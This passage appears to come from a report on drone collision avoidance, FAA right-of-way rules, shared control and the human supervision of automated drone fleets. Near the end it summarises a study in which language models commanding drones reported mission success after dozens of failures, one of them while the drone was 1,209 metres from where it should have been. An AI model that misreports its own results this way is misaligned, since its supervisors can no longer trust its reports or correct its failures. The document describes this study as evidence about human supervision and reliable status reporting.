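Q(s, a) is the total expected cost of taking action a in state s. C is the immediate cost, and P is the probability that state s′ comes next. The last term is the cost of the best action available in s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The computer starts at the moment when horizontal separation runs out, when the cost is known to be high if the aircraft are at the same altitude and zero if they are far apart vertically. It then uses those values to calculate the costs one time step earlier, and repeats this until the table covers the whole encounter, a method called dynamic programming.

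Suppose, using invented numbers, that a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an alert a penalty of 50, leaving aside any later alerts. Early in an encounter, waiting carries a 0.2 percent risk of collision, for an expected penalty of 20. Climbing now would cut the risk to 0.05 percent, but the expected penalty would be 5 + 50 = 55, so the system does not alert. Ten seconds later, waiting carries a 3 percent risk and an expected penalty of 300, while climbing carries a 0.5 percent risk and an expected penalty of 50 + 50 = 100, so the system now advises a climb.

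Some choices in the finished table look odd at first. If both aircraft are level at nearly the same altitude and there is still time, it is often best to wait, because the other aircraft will probably drift up or down and make it clearer whether to climb or descend. The table also contains no advice for the last moments before a collision that neither a climb nor a descent could prevent.

In flight, ACAS X only has to look up the answer, which takes very little computing. The sensors never give the exact state, however, so the system considers several possible states and weights each action's penalties by their probability. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the other aircraft will pass safely below and a 20 percent chance that it is at the same altitude. Doing nothing has a penalty of 0 in the first case and 100 in the second, for a weighted average of 20. Climbing has penalties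 of 10 and 15, for an average of 11. The system therefore advises a climb, whereas one that used only the most likely altitude would give no advice.

ACAS X adds further penalties during the lookup, for instance to discourage a descent close to the ground. If two aircraft have compatible systems, the one with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends the other a restriction such as "Do Not Climb". When several aircraft are nearby, the system finds the worst result each action could have with any of them, then picks the action whose worst result is least bad.

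The table is neither a learned component, since nobody trained it, nor a set of handwritten rules. Researchers have compressed such tables into neural networks and used mathematical proof to check some of the networks' behaviour.

### The version for small drones

A small drone can't climb as fast as an airliner, so the drone versions of ACAS X use slower climbs and descents and add left and right turns. The state used for turns includes the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its relative heading and both aircraft's horizontal speeds. Turns are also harder to coordinate, because two aircraft meeting head-on should both turn right or both turn left, but if one is overtaking the other they should turn in opposite directions.

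The version for drones under 55 pounds is ACAS sXu. *A Survey on Detection, Tracking, and Classification of Aerial Threats* (2022) describes a system that can work without a person, avoid both crewed aircraft and other drones, and get its information from onboard sensors, usually radar, or from a data link between aircraft. However, FAA officials told GAO that the adaptation of ACAS for BVLOS drones was still at an early stage.

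Even with good decision software, a drone needs good sensors to avoid other aircraft. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025), a paper on camera-based avoidance, points out that most existing systems need special sensors that are hard to fit on a small drone. It also argues that the simple manoeuvres designed for large drones are too coarse for crowded airspace, where small drones may need a wider choice of actions.

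### Measuring the benefit with a risk ratio

Near collisions are the usual measure of safety, because actual collisions are too rare. In crewed aviation, a near mid-air collision means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. (Researchers have proposed a smaller zone for small drones.) The risk ratio compares the same set of encounters with and without the system:

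risk ratio = near collisions with the system / near collisions without it

If a set of simulated encounters produces 10 near collisions without the system and 2 with it, the ratio is 2 / 10 = 0.2, meaning the system has removed 80 percent of the risk. A ratio of 1 means no benefit, and a ratio above 1 means the system causes more near collisions than it prevents. Katz and colleagues cite estimates that TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft has it and 62 when both do, which correspond to ratios of roughly 0.13 and 0.02.

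With such small counts, one more near collision would have raised the ratio from 0.2 to 0.3, so developers need far more encounters. They generate these encounters from statistical models of how aircraft really fly. The models behind ACAS X are based on nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. Developers also make dangerous encounters more common in the simulation, then correct the result for their increased frequency.

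Flight tests are too expensive to supply the numbers directly, and ASTM (2026), a standards body, describes using them instead to check the accuracy of the simulation's models. NRC Canada's *Transport Canada Airborne Detect and Avoid Flight Trials 2022/2023* (2024) tested three airborne sensors and concluded that each combination of sensor, drone and airspace needs its own assessment, so a good result for one drone may not apply to another.

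ASTM also limits the ratio for smaller drones. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) reports that the 2020 edition of the standard set the limit at 0.18 for encounters with broadcasting aircraft and 0.30 for encounters with those that don't broadcast. The 0.30 limit was still in the 2023 edition. The system with a ratio of 0.2 would therefore pass against a glider without ADS-B but fail against a helicopter with it. A separate limit of 0.5 for non-broadcasting aircraft applies to losing "well clear", a larger buffer that extends 2,000 feet horizontally. ASTM published a new edition in May 2025, which may have different figures. Its *Revision of F3442-25 Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* includes a review of the risk ratios.

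The 2025 edition of ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* covers only drones up to 25 feet across and slower than 100 knots, in places where they are expected to meet a light crewed aircraft no more than once every four days on average. The ratio doesn't account for how often encounters happen, so a drone with a ratio of 0.2 in busy airspace could have more near collisions than one with 0.3 in a quiet valley.

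A limit of 0.30 allows almost a third of the near collisions to remain, which sounds lax until one looks at how well pilots see each other. Underhill and colleagues use a formula for the rate at which a pilot spots another aircraft:

λ = β × (A / r²) × e^(−2.996 r / R)

A pilot's chance of spotting another aircraft depends on its visible area (A), its distance (r), the visibility (R) and how effectively the pilot searches (β). *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024), from the FAA-funded university alliance ASSURE, estimated β at 2,859 from flight tests. A small Cessna seen from the front has an area of about 110 square feet. In visibility of ten nautical miles, a pilot one nautical mile away would have about a 0.6 percent chance of spotting it in any one second. At half that distance, the chance would be 2.9 percent. A drone with a hundredth of the Cessna's area would have about a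 hundredth of the chance of being spotted at the same distance.

In ASSURE's own flights, mostly with student pilots, the pilots spotted a light aircraft in 55 of 60 encounters, a helicopter in 33 of 79 and a drone in 22 of 50. They saw the drone at an average distance of 2,073 feet. The drone had an 18-foot wingspan, far larger than a typical delivery drone's, and the pilots were overtaking it, so they approached it more slowly than they would have head-on.

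ASSURE then simulated thousands of encounters between pilots with this sort of eyesight and found risk ratios broadly in line with 0.30. This is evidence that the limit matches current practice, though the FAA has yet to review the work. When two crewed aircraft meet, either pilot may see the other aircraft, but a crewed pilot will usually miss a small drone. ASSURE therefore argues that the drone has to do as well alone as two pilots do together.

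### Gaps in the FAA's plans

GAO's February 2026 report found that the FAA has a goal for this problem but no detailed plan. The FAA wants the first parts of a system in which every aircraft shares its location electronically to be in place by about 2035. ADS-B can't provide this, because drones aren't allowed to transmit on it and many crewed aircraft don't. Officials at the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, told GAO that ADS-B alone is not a reliable way to detect and avoid aircraft. The FAA therefore expects industry to develop a new two-way communication technology that meets standards the FAA will write.

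GAO found that the FAA had not set out who would do what, or by when. One FAA roadmap shows work on detect and avoid for drones running from 2024 to 2030, but its milestones stop in 2026. FAA officials said they had put their limited resources into the BVLOS rule and waivers instead. GAO recommended that the agency set roles, estimated costs and technical milestones, and the Department of Transportation agreed. Congress wants an integrated plan for the future airspace by May 2027.

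Existing substitutes also have problems. Remote ID, which drones broadcast to identify themselves to police and others, wasn't designed to warn pilots, and one study found that the range of approved beacons varies greatly. The FAA has published minimum standards for a simpler beacon for crewed aircraft, but no manufacturer has made one, partly because of the cost. In 2024 the FAA tested portable ADS-B transmitters, which could suit gliders and balloons. The signal weakened depending on where the pilot mounted the device, which way it faced and how the aircraft was built.

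### Who should give way

Under current US rules for small drones, a drone must yield to every other aircraft. The FAA's proposed Part 108 would change that. As the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) explains, a drone flying under the new rule would normally have the right of way over a crewed aircraft, with four exceptions. The drone would have to yield if the crewed aircraft

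- is broadcasting its position by ADS-B Out or another approved device,
- is in Class B or C airspace, which surrounds busy airports,
- is taking off from or landing at an airport or heliport, or
- is over an area in the highest category of population density.

Drones would have to be able to detect aircraft that do not broadcast their position in Class B and C airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere, a balloon pilot without a transmitter would have to keep clear of a drone that might be unable to detect the balloon.

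The FAA considered requiring ADS-B Out on all crewed aircraft below 500 feet but decided it would cost pilots too much. It instead proposed letting any pilot keep the right of way by carrying a cheap portable device. That would solve much of the problem if a suitable device were on sale. When the FAA reopened the proposal for comment in January 2026, it was still asking which devices existed and how quickly others could reach the market.

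More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the original proposal were about the right of way. The first response from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association was guarded. Its article *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes* supported the safe integration of drones and promised that the association would examine the right-of-way rules and any equipment requirements. Others were more hostile. Ambrose's *Rulemaking Watch* reports that the airline pilots' union ALPA strongly objected to shifting responsibility for avoiding collisions from drone operators to pilots of crewed aircraft. The union also warned that more cockpit alerts could distract pilots or make them less careful about looking out. Balloon, paraglider and ultralight pilots said that they often can't carry the equipment and can't manoeuvre quickly enough to dodge a drone.

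ASSURE's flight tests support the pilots' practical objection, since nobody can give way to an aircraft they haven't seen. The FAA had raised a similar concern. In 2022, an advisory committee recommended that crewed aircraft without position-sharing equipment yield to drones. The FAA told GAO that this failed to account for low-flying aircraft without ADS-B and for police and military flights with it switched off. The FAA's own proposal protects such aircraft in the four excepted situations, but the problem remains elsewhere.

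Supporters of the change argue that it would spare drones from carrying expensive sensors. Delivery companies disagree with each other about whether to require such equipment. Amazon Prime Air wants every drone flying under Part 108 to have detect and avoid, and says its delivery flights show that the equipment also helps with birds, kites and other unexpected obstacles. Wing, the drone-delivery company owned by Alphabet, opposes a requirement to detect non-broadcasting aircraft. It argues that in some kinds of operation the safety benefit would be too small to justify the added weight and complexity. Both companies have a commercial interest in the outcome, and Ambrose notes that large companies already using some form of detect and avoid tended to favour a mandate.

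Two drone trade groups proposed different compromises. The Small UAV Coalition would let crewed aircraft below 500 feet keep priority only if they broadcast. The Commercial Drone Alliance would still have drones yield to aircraft that broadcast, but would require every crewed aircraft below 500 feet to do so. Either proposal would make it much easier for drones to detect crewed aircraft, but would burden the pilots whom the FAA had wanted to spare.

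Ambrose expects the final rule to reaffirm the right of way of crewed aircraft, at least in low-altitude airspace that they share with drones.

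## How control is divided between people and software

When a drone has to give way, either the remote pilot or the software flies the manoeuvre, depending on how the designers and the operator have divided control. Arrangements range from the pilot flying manually throughout to the software flying and alerting the pilot only when something goes wrong.

### Hand flying with stabilisation

In hand flying, the pilot steers with the sticks and has to keep the drone clear of obstacles, while the autopilot controls the motors.

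The pilot already has control, so there is no takeover, but the amount of help from the software can change suddenly. A drone that loses satellite positioning and has no camera system to replace it can still keep itself level, but it drifts with the wind until the pilot corrects it. Singapore's drone licence covers this skill (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026, *FleetScape*).

### Blocking or correcting a command

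The next arrangement adds software between the sticks and the autopilot. The pilot enters the same commands as before, but the software can change dangerous ones.

A safety filter replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one. Suppose a drone is 10 metres from a wall and must stay at least 2 metres away, which leaves 8 metres to spare. A simple filter might limit the drone's speed toward the wall, in metres per second, to half the spare distance in metres, which is 4 here. If the pilot commands 6 metres per second toward the wall and 1 sideways, the filter reduces the 6 to 4 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. The limit falls to zero at the 2-metre margin, but the pilot can still fly along the wall or back away.

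A drone can't change speed instantly, so the filter has to start braking early enough. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) therefore has the filter apply its limits to acceleration. Engineers also have to make sure that when several obstacles are nearby, the filter still leaves at least one command the drone can carry out. *Variable-Scaling Rate Control for Collision-Free Teleoperation of an Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* (2019) instead changes how strongly the drone responds to the stick.

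The pilot takes over by switching off obstacle avoidance, for example to photograph a chimney from closer than the safety margin allows. Leaving it on doesn't guarantee safety, since it can't protect the drone from a wire its sensors have missed.

### Shared control

In shared control, the pilot and the software both steer. *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control for Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) describes designs that switch control between them, designs in which the person supervises and the software assists, and designs that blend their commands. Blending follows a short formula:

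final command = a × human command + (1 − a) × software command

Blending takes a weighted average of the pilot's and the software's commands, in which the number a, between 0 and 1, is the pilot's share of control. If a is 0.4 and the pilot commands a descent at 2 metres per second while the software commands 0.5, the drone descends at 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1 metres per second. When a is 1 the pilot has full control, and when it is 0 the software does. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) therefore treats a complete handover as a special case of blending.

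Some systems keep a constant, as *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) does for robots on the ground. Others change it during the task. (An instructor could also raise a as a learner improves.)

Blending the pilot's command with the software's can produce a worse command than either one alone. If the pilot steers left around a tree and the software steers right at the same speed, giving the commands equal weight cancels the sideways movement and the drone flies into the tree. The software therefore needs a good estimate of what the pilot is trying to do.

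One common method lists the pilot's possible goals and gives each a probability. Suppose a drone is near two landing pads, A and B, which are equally likely at first. The pilot pushes the stick in a direction they would choose 60 percent of the time if the goal were A and 20 percent of the time if it were B. The probability of A rises to 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 75 percent. A second push like the first raises it to 90 percent. *SAPS* (2026) describes a simpler signal, used by the researchers Jain and Argall, which measures how closely the human and software commands align in direction.

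The software can then set its share of control according to its confidence. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) measures uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each goal. Two equally likely landing pads give an entropy of 1, and a 95 to 5 split gives 0.29. High entropy is a reason to leave more control with the person.

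Shared control can help a great deal when the estimate is right. In *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* (2022), 28 people tried to land a drone on one of nine platforms where depth was hard to judge. They succeeded in 51.4 percent of attempts alone and 98.2 percent with a learned assistant that used two depth cameras. Beginners with the assistant did as well as experienced pilots who also had it, and better than the best unassisted pilots. The researchers chose a task that people find difficult and cameras make easier, so the gain would probably be smaller on an open landing pad.

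*Learning to Assist Drone Landings* (2020) also found a large improvement in an earlier test with 33 people and a simulated drone. However, the assistant's ability to estimate the pilot's intention limited how often the drone landed on the correct platform.

Software that misjudges what a person is trying to do can be worse than no assistance. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) describes a robot-arm experiment in which the object people wanted lay between two objects on the software's list of possible goals. The software kept switching between the two wrong objects while people tried to steer toward the right one, and they did significantly better with manual control. One participant thought the robot was "stuck in an infinite loop". The software's high confidence didn't prevent the error, because the correct goal wasn't on its list. In *Assisting for Open-Ended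 Tasks* (2026), users complained that one assistant "often resisted their inputs" and that another kept interrupting them with the wrong goal.

Showing people the software's current estimate of their goal helps. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), every form of feedback reduced the number of times the predicted goal changed. A drone's screen could highlight the chosen landing pad. The pilot also needs an immediate way to set a to 1, because a fixed-wing drone has to keep flying during a disagreement, whereas a robot arm can usually stop.

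### Waypoints, goals and supervision by exception

On a waypoint flight, such as the roof survey, the pilot enters the route and the software controls how the drone follows it. The pilot can take over by pausing the mission, moving a waypoint or switching to the sticks. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) for the delivery company Manna requires preplanned waypoint routes that the drones follow automatically, and allows manual flight "as necessary".

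With some drone software, the pilot enters only a destination and the software chooses the route. The American drone maker Skydio sells such a function, called Pathfinder, to police forces. Player and Stoltz (2026), who both work for Skydio, write in *The BVLOS Revolution Continues* that Pathfinder takes account of terrain, buildings and altitude limits, and that the pilot can take manual control with one click. A pilot who didn't choose the route may not know where the drone will turn next, so the screen should show the planned path before the pilot needs to intervene.

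In supervision by exception, the pilot enters little or nothing for an individual flight. Wing (2022) describes software that plans each route, checks the aircraft's condition, flags problems and handles many of them itself, while pilots in an office monitor the whole system and respond only as needed. If a drone needs moving on its charging pad, a ground worker goes to it. To take over, the pilot usually sends an instruction such as "return" or "land". The proposed Part 108 would bar joystick control in routine BVLOS flight.

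Some systems announce an action and carry it out unless the supervisor objects. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) tested a version that gave people 30 seconds to veto each action. Because silence counts as approval, a distracted supervisor approves every action by default.

### Taking over and handing back

To take over, a pilot has to notice the problem, select the right drone, work out where it is and which way it faces, and start steering. Xu and colleagues timed this in a simulator where one person in a mixed-reality headset supervised drones inspecting buildings. Pilots needed about 5 seconds to take in the situation and another 33 to fly the drone by hand. Planning a new route took about 51 seconds.

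*Wing Drone Delivery* (Raju, 2026) gives a cruising speed of 104 kilometres an hour. At that speed, a drone travels about 145 metres before a pilot who takes five seconds to reach the controls can act, so only software can respond fast enough to an obstacle that appears at short range.

Xu and colleagues let the pilot steer only one drone at a time, while the others continued automatically, held position or returned home. The map marked the manually controlled drone in yellow. This guards against mode error, in which a person is wrong about which mode a drone is in. An early version of the display zoomed in on the selected drone, turned the map to match it and followed it. That made takeovers faster, but pilots lost track of the rest of the fleet, so the designers chose a gentler zoom.

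Handing control back to the software also needs care. After a drone in the simulator finished a route that the pilot had added, it resumed inspecting at the nearest building surface, which might not be where it had left off. A pilot who didn't expect this could mistake it for a fault.

### When the radio link fails

Without a radio link, the pilot can't take over, so the drone has to follow a procedure stored on board. A software timer usually starts the procedure if no message arrives from the control station for a set number of seconds.

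A drone that loses its control link could hover, return home, land or continue its mission. Hovering allows time for the link to recover but drains the battery. Returning home usually brings the drone closer to the antenna, though the route may cross people or obstacles. Landing at once avoids a long unsupervised flight but may put the drone down in a road.

Under Manna's waiver, a drone that loses its link to the pilot first follows a predetermined route to regain the link. If that fails and the pilot can no longer direct it, the drone follows the lost-link procedure described in the company's application. The return route must stay inside the approved area. Each drone must carry an independent flight termination system, which can bring it down within that area if the command system fails. The control station must alert the pilot to the lost link. Before operations begin, the pilot must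 check the signal along the whole route.

According to Player and Stoltz, Skydio's drones return and land automatically when they lose the connection, and go to a designated safe area if they can't land in their dock.

Other aircraft are still a risk. If the drone relies on an ADS-B receiver on the ground, a broken link also cuts off that receiver's warnings. The pilot may still be able to warn other people. For example, when Manna flies within three miles of an airport, its crew must have a way to reach the airport's management by radio or telephone.

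When one pilot controls several drones, a fault in the control station can also cut the link to all of them at once. The drones then need return routes and landing places that don't conflict.

### How many drones one person can supervise

Supervision by exception leaves the pilot with spare time, and in one-to-many operation the pilot uses it to supervise other drones. Researchers estimate how many drones one person can supervise, called the fan-out, from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a drone can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to attend to it.

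fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each drone can be neglected for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of interaction, one pilot can control 9 / 1 + 1 = 10 drones. The pilot gives each drone one minute in turn and gets back to the first just as its nine minutes run out, which leaves no time for anything else. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70 percent of the time, a limit that would allow seven drones here.

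A drone may also have to wait for help, either because the pilot is busy with another drone or because the pilot hasn't noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Two minutes of waiting reduces the estimate to 9 / (1 + 2) + 1 = 4 drones.

Cummings and Mitchell measured the effect of waiting by having 12 people each supervise four simulated military drones with one of four kinds of decision aid. Including the time drones spent waiting for a person lowered the estimated number of drones one person could handle by 36 to 67 percent. The drop was smallest with the most automated aid, which gave people 30 seconds to veto its decisions. Most of the waiting occurred because people hadn't noticed a problem. Those delays averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds when drones were queuing for a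 person's attention.

Unexpectedly, people using the aid that recommended schedule changes became so absorbed in removing future bottlenecks that they overlooked drones that already needed help. Only three people used each aid, so the percentages are rough, but they show how far an estimate can fall when it includes human delays.

### What the formula leaves out

Both versions use averages, which don't show how often emergencies coincide. Suppose ten drones each need attention 10 percent of the time, independently of one another. At any moment, there is a 26 percent chance that at least two need it. Bad weather or jamming would raise that chance by affecting many drones together. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots would keep one person busy for only 8.5 to 30.8 percent of the time, depending on the task, but warns that these averages don't establish a maximum for simultaneous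 alerts or waiting times.

Neglect time and interaction time can also change for the same drone. Olsen and Goodrich point out in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* that people who distrust a robot intervene sooner, which shortens its neglect time. Each additional robot also gives the person more to remember, so interactions take longer. Designers can lengthen neglect time by making a robot slower, but this doesn't get any more work done.

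The formula also has no term for the consequences of a late response, which can range from wasted time for a hovering inspection drone to a crash for one with a failing battery.

Xu and colleagues estimated how many drones one person can supervise, known as the fan-out, and compared the estimate with pilots' performance. In their simulation, a drone needed attention every 263 seconds on average and each interaction took about 25 seconds, which gave a fan-out of 10.6. Six experienced pilots then supervised 5, 10 and 15 drones.

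| Drones | Awareness of drone status (0 to 1) | Points inspected per drone | Points inspected by the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 39.6 | 198 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 38.2 | 382 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 32.1 | about 480 |

Ten drones did almost twice as much work as five, in line with the estimate, but the pilots knew much less about the drones' condition. Each drone did less work in the fleet of 15, which may be partly because there were only 532 points to inspect. Most of the professional pilots considered five drones realistic for real flights, and one said they would fly 15 only in a simulator.

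### Ratios in delivery and police work

Regulators have approved much larger fleets for delivery. Raju of Wing listed the company's ratios at an international aviation meeting on 13 May 2026. Two fall under US rules, one under Part 135, which covers air carriers, and the other under Part 107.

| Organisation | Maximum drones per pilot | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing, US, Part 135 | 32 | Listed in May 2026 | Raju |
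| Wing, US, Part 107 | 100 | Listed in May 2026 | Raju |
| Wing, Australia | 50 | Listed in May 2026 | Raju |
| Manna, US, Part 107 | 10 | From August 2026 | FAA |
| Las Vegas police | 4 | September 2025 | Player and Stoltz |
| New York Power Authority | 4 | January 2026 | Player and Stoltz |
| Twelve other US police and sheriff's agencies | 4 | March 2026 | Player and Stoltz |

These figures are legal maximums, and their conditions differ. Under Part 135, a Wing pilot may supervise at most six "nests" (the sites where the drones are based), but under Part 107 there is no such limit. Manna's waiver doesn't allow it to carry other people's property for payment. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Wing allowed 50 drones per pilot that summer, but only in areas closed to everyone not taking part.

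The limits also apply only to drones in use at the same time. Design Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver Allowing One Pilot to Fly Up to Six* reports on Sunflower Labs, whose security drones fly for up to eight hours a day. The company calculates that one pilot with six drones in the air at once could support at least 18 installed systems.

Wing's ratios are possible only if its drones rarely need a person's help. In Xu and colleagues' simulator, a manual takeover took 38 seconds. If every intervention took that long and no drone had to wait, a pilot with 32 drones could help each one about once every 20 minutes, and a pilot with 100 could help each one once every hour or slightly more. A ten-kilometre delivery takes about six minutes each way at cruising speed, so most flights would have to finish without help. This is consistent with Wing's statement that individual flights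 don't require human interaction, but a pilot could still face several emergencies at once.

Police flights need more attention because the pilot has to watch the scene as well as the aircraft. In most of Player and Stoltz's police examples, one drone is at an incident while another flies to relieve it or returns to its dock. A pilot can pause, lower or recall the whole fleet with one click, which would help if a helicopter approached. Player and Stoltz present Skydio's automation as the answer to the FAA's concern about workload, but they give no workload measurements.

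Police pilots still rarely fly several drones at once. More than 1,100 American public safety organisations have waivers for remote flight at low altitude, but Skydio's announcement named only 13 police and sheriff's agencies with permission to fly several drones per pilot. DroneXL (2026) noted in March that the conditions of those waivers were not published with the announcement. Player and Stoltz describe a new streamlined process for obtaining them, but Autonomy Global's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders*, also from March, describes case-by-case review that typically limits each pilot to about four drones. In August, DroneXL reported that the FAA's expedited police waiver still assumed one pilot per drone and that flying several required individual review.

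## How well people supervise automated flight

As drones automate more of their flight, safety depends more on the remote pilot noticing rare problems and knowing how to respond. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest, including the hardest ones, to the operator. The operator must also watch for faults in a system that rarely has any, and people can't do this well for long. When a fault does occur, the operator must step in at short notice, using skills that have faded from lack of use. Better automation makes this worse in one respect, because operators get less practice when faults are rarer.

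Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants, but the argument also applies to the roof survey. The autopilot flies the easy passes, and the surveyor has to take over for the gusty minute beside the chimney after twenty minutes of watching.

### Attention when little happens

A remote pilot may watch a drone follow a pipeline for three hours without having to do anything. Attention fades in these conditions, and psychologists call the resulting drop in performance a vigilance decrement. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues quote a military Predator drone pilot who said that 90 percent of the time was "sheer boredom".

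In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) reproduced that boredom in a laboratory. Thirty people each supervised four simulated unmanned vehicles on a four-hour search mission. Software planned the search and prompted them to make a decision every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. The participants sat in groups of three with snacks, magazines, phones and the internet, because real control rooms also have distractions. Required tasks took less than 2 percent of the session, or under five minutes. Participants also took on optional tasks, such as adding search areas, and were busy for about 11 percent of the session in total. They were distracted for almost half of it.

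Distraction lowered performance less than one might expect. The best performer watched the screen for most of the session, but the second-best scored only 1 percent lower while distracted for almost a third of it (about 45 percent, according to Mkrtchyan and colleagues). Four of the top five were distracted for more than a third of the time. The second-best performer switched attention away and back in a regular pattern. This probably worked because the vehicles moved slowly and most events could wait a little, which would not be true of a helicopter on a converging course.

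Performance declines early when the task requires continuous watching. Kelley, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations*, tested 22 US soldiers on a simulated four-hour drone mission in which they had to judge either 4 or 19 events a minute. At both rates, performance began to fall after 15 minutes and levelled off by 45 minutes. Schedules at the time often allowed eight-hour shifts.

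In *Vigilance and Automation Dependence in Operation of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS)* (Wohleber et al., 2019), 131 people carried out surveillance with several simulated drones for two hours, helped by an automated aid. Their accuracy on the harder of two tasks fell over the session, especially for those whose aid was less reliable.

These experiments don't separate tiredness from the effect of having nothing to do. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*. Twelve people supervised a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes and judged whether each of its actions followed a rule. The gap between actions varied from 8 to 92 seconds. People responded more slowly after longer gaps, even after the analysis accounted for time into the session. The sample was small, and the gaps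 were much shorter than those on a pipeline patrol.

### Losing track of the drone and its mode

A pilot can watch the screen and still misunderstand the flight. Psychologists use the term situation awareness for perceiving what matters, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. A pilot might see that the battery is at 30 percent, understand that the drone is flying home into a headwind, and realise that it won't get there. If the pilot misses any of these steps, the battery may run out before the drone gets home.

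Drone displays make this harder. Xu and colleagues point out that many show the camera picture, telemetry and map separately, so the pilot has to combine them mentally. The pilot must also keep converting directions, because when the drone is facing the pilot, pushing the stick right moves it to the pilot's left.

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, had eighteen people watch a simulated self-driving car or drone while up to three other vehicles closed in on it, then rate their own awareness and workload. With screens alone, people rated their awareness at 21.3 on average for the car and 16.0 for the drone, and rated their workload higher for the drone. Threats to the car came from eight positions on one level, but threats to the drone came from fourteen positions at three altitudes. The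 awareness ratings need some caution, since Wang and colleagues cite evidence that the questionnaire reflects people's confidence more closely than their knowledge.

Mode confusion is a narrower failure, in which the pilot knows where the drone is but is wrong about what the software will do next. Suppose the surveyor lets go of the sticks near the chimney, expecting the drone to stay put. If the satellite signal has just dropped out and the autopilot has switched from holding position to holding only height, the wind may carry the drone into the brickwork. The only sign of the change may be a different word in the corner of the tablet.

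A language model that commands a drone can give its human supervisor false status reports. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) describes 1,037 trials, 27 of them on real aircraft, in which a model commanded a drone and reported back to a person. The mission failed in 124 trials, and in 62 of those the model reported success. In 5 cases it repeated a false status from the control software, and in 23 it misread an accurate message, usually by treating the acceptance of a movement command as proof that the drone had arrived. Nothing in the software's messages supported the other 34 claims of success. One model reported the mission complete beside a position reading that put the drone 1,209 metres from its launch point. The paper's remedy is to have the component that tracks the drone's state produce the status message.

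### Too much trust and too little

If those models also reported all 913 of their successes, about one report of success in sixteen was false. A pilot who checked every report would usually find nothing wrong and might well stop checking. Over-trust can develop this way, and to the pilot it seems justified by experience. Under-trust develops from bad experience. After several collision warnings about birds, a pilot may dismiss one about an aircraft, or take over from software that was handling the situation well.

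Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, tested whether explanations help people decide when to believe software that detects cyberattacks on drones. The 57 participants had some background in AI. Each reviewed 20 of the software's verdicts, which the researchers had chosen so that 14 were right and 6 were wrong. One group got no explanation, another could explore the reasons on a dashboard, and the third could question a chatbot. The researchers compared each person's first answer with the final one.

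| Average result | No explanation | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Agreement with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Changed a wrong answer when the software was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept a right answer when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

A person who accepted every verdict from the software would have scored 70 percent. People who saw no explanation scored lower, so on balance they trusted the software too little. People who used the chatbot scored about 70 percent, but when they were right and the software was wrong, they nearly always accepted its verdict. The explanations seem to have raised accuracy mainly by making people agree with the software more often, which helps only while the software is usually right. Reviewers are there to catch the software's errors, and the explanations made them worse at it.

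The difference between the two aids did not show up in people's trust ratings, which averaged 4.20 for the dashboard and 4.23 for the chatbot. The task was a review after the event, and a pilot with seconds to decide would have even less chance to examine the evidence.

### Taking over, handing back and staying in practice

Research on cars gives some idea of how long people need to resume control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of takeovers from automated driving, found average times ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Drivers generally responded faster in emergencies and more slowly when busy with another task, particularly a mentally demanding one. A Wing delivery drone flying at 104 kilometres an hour would travel about 80 metres in the mean time and about 570 metres in the slowest study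 average.

A remote pilot will probably need longer to respond than a driver, because a driver faces the road and can feel the car brake. In Xu and colleagues' drone simulator, pilots needed about five seconds just to take in the situation. A pilot can also respond quickly but badly, by grabbing the sticks within a second and pushing them the wrong way.

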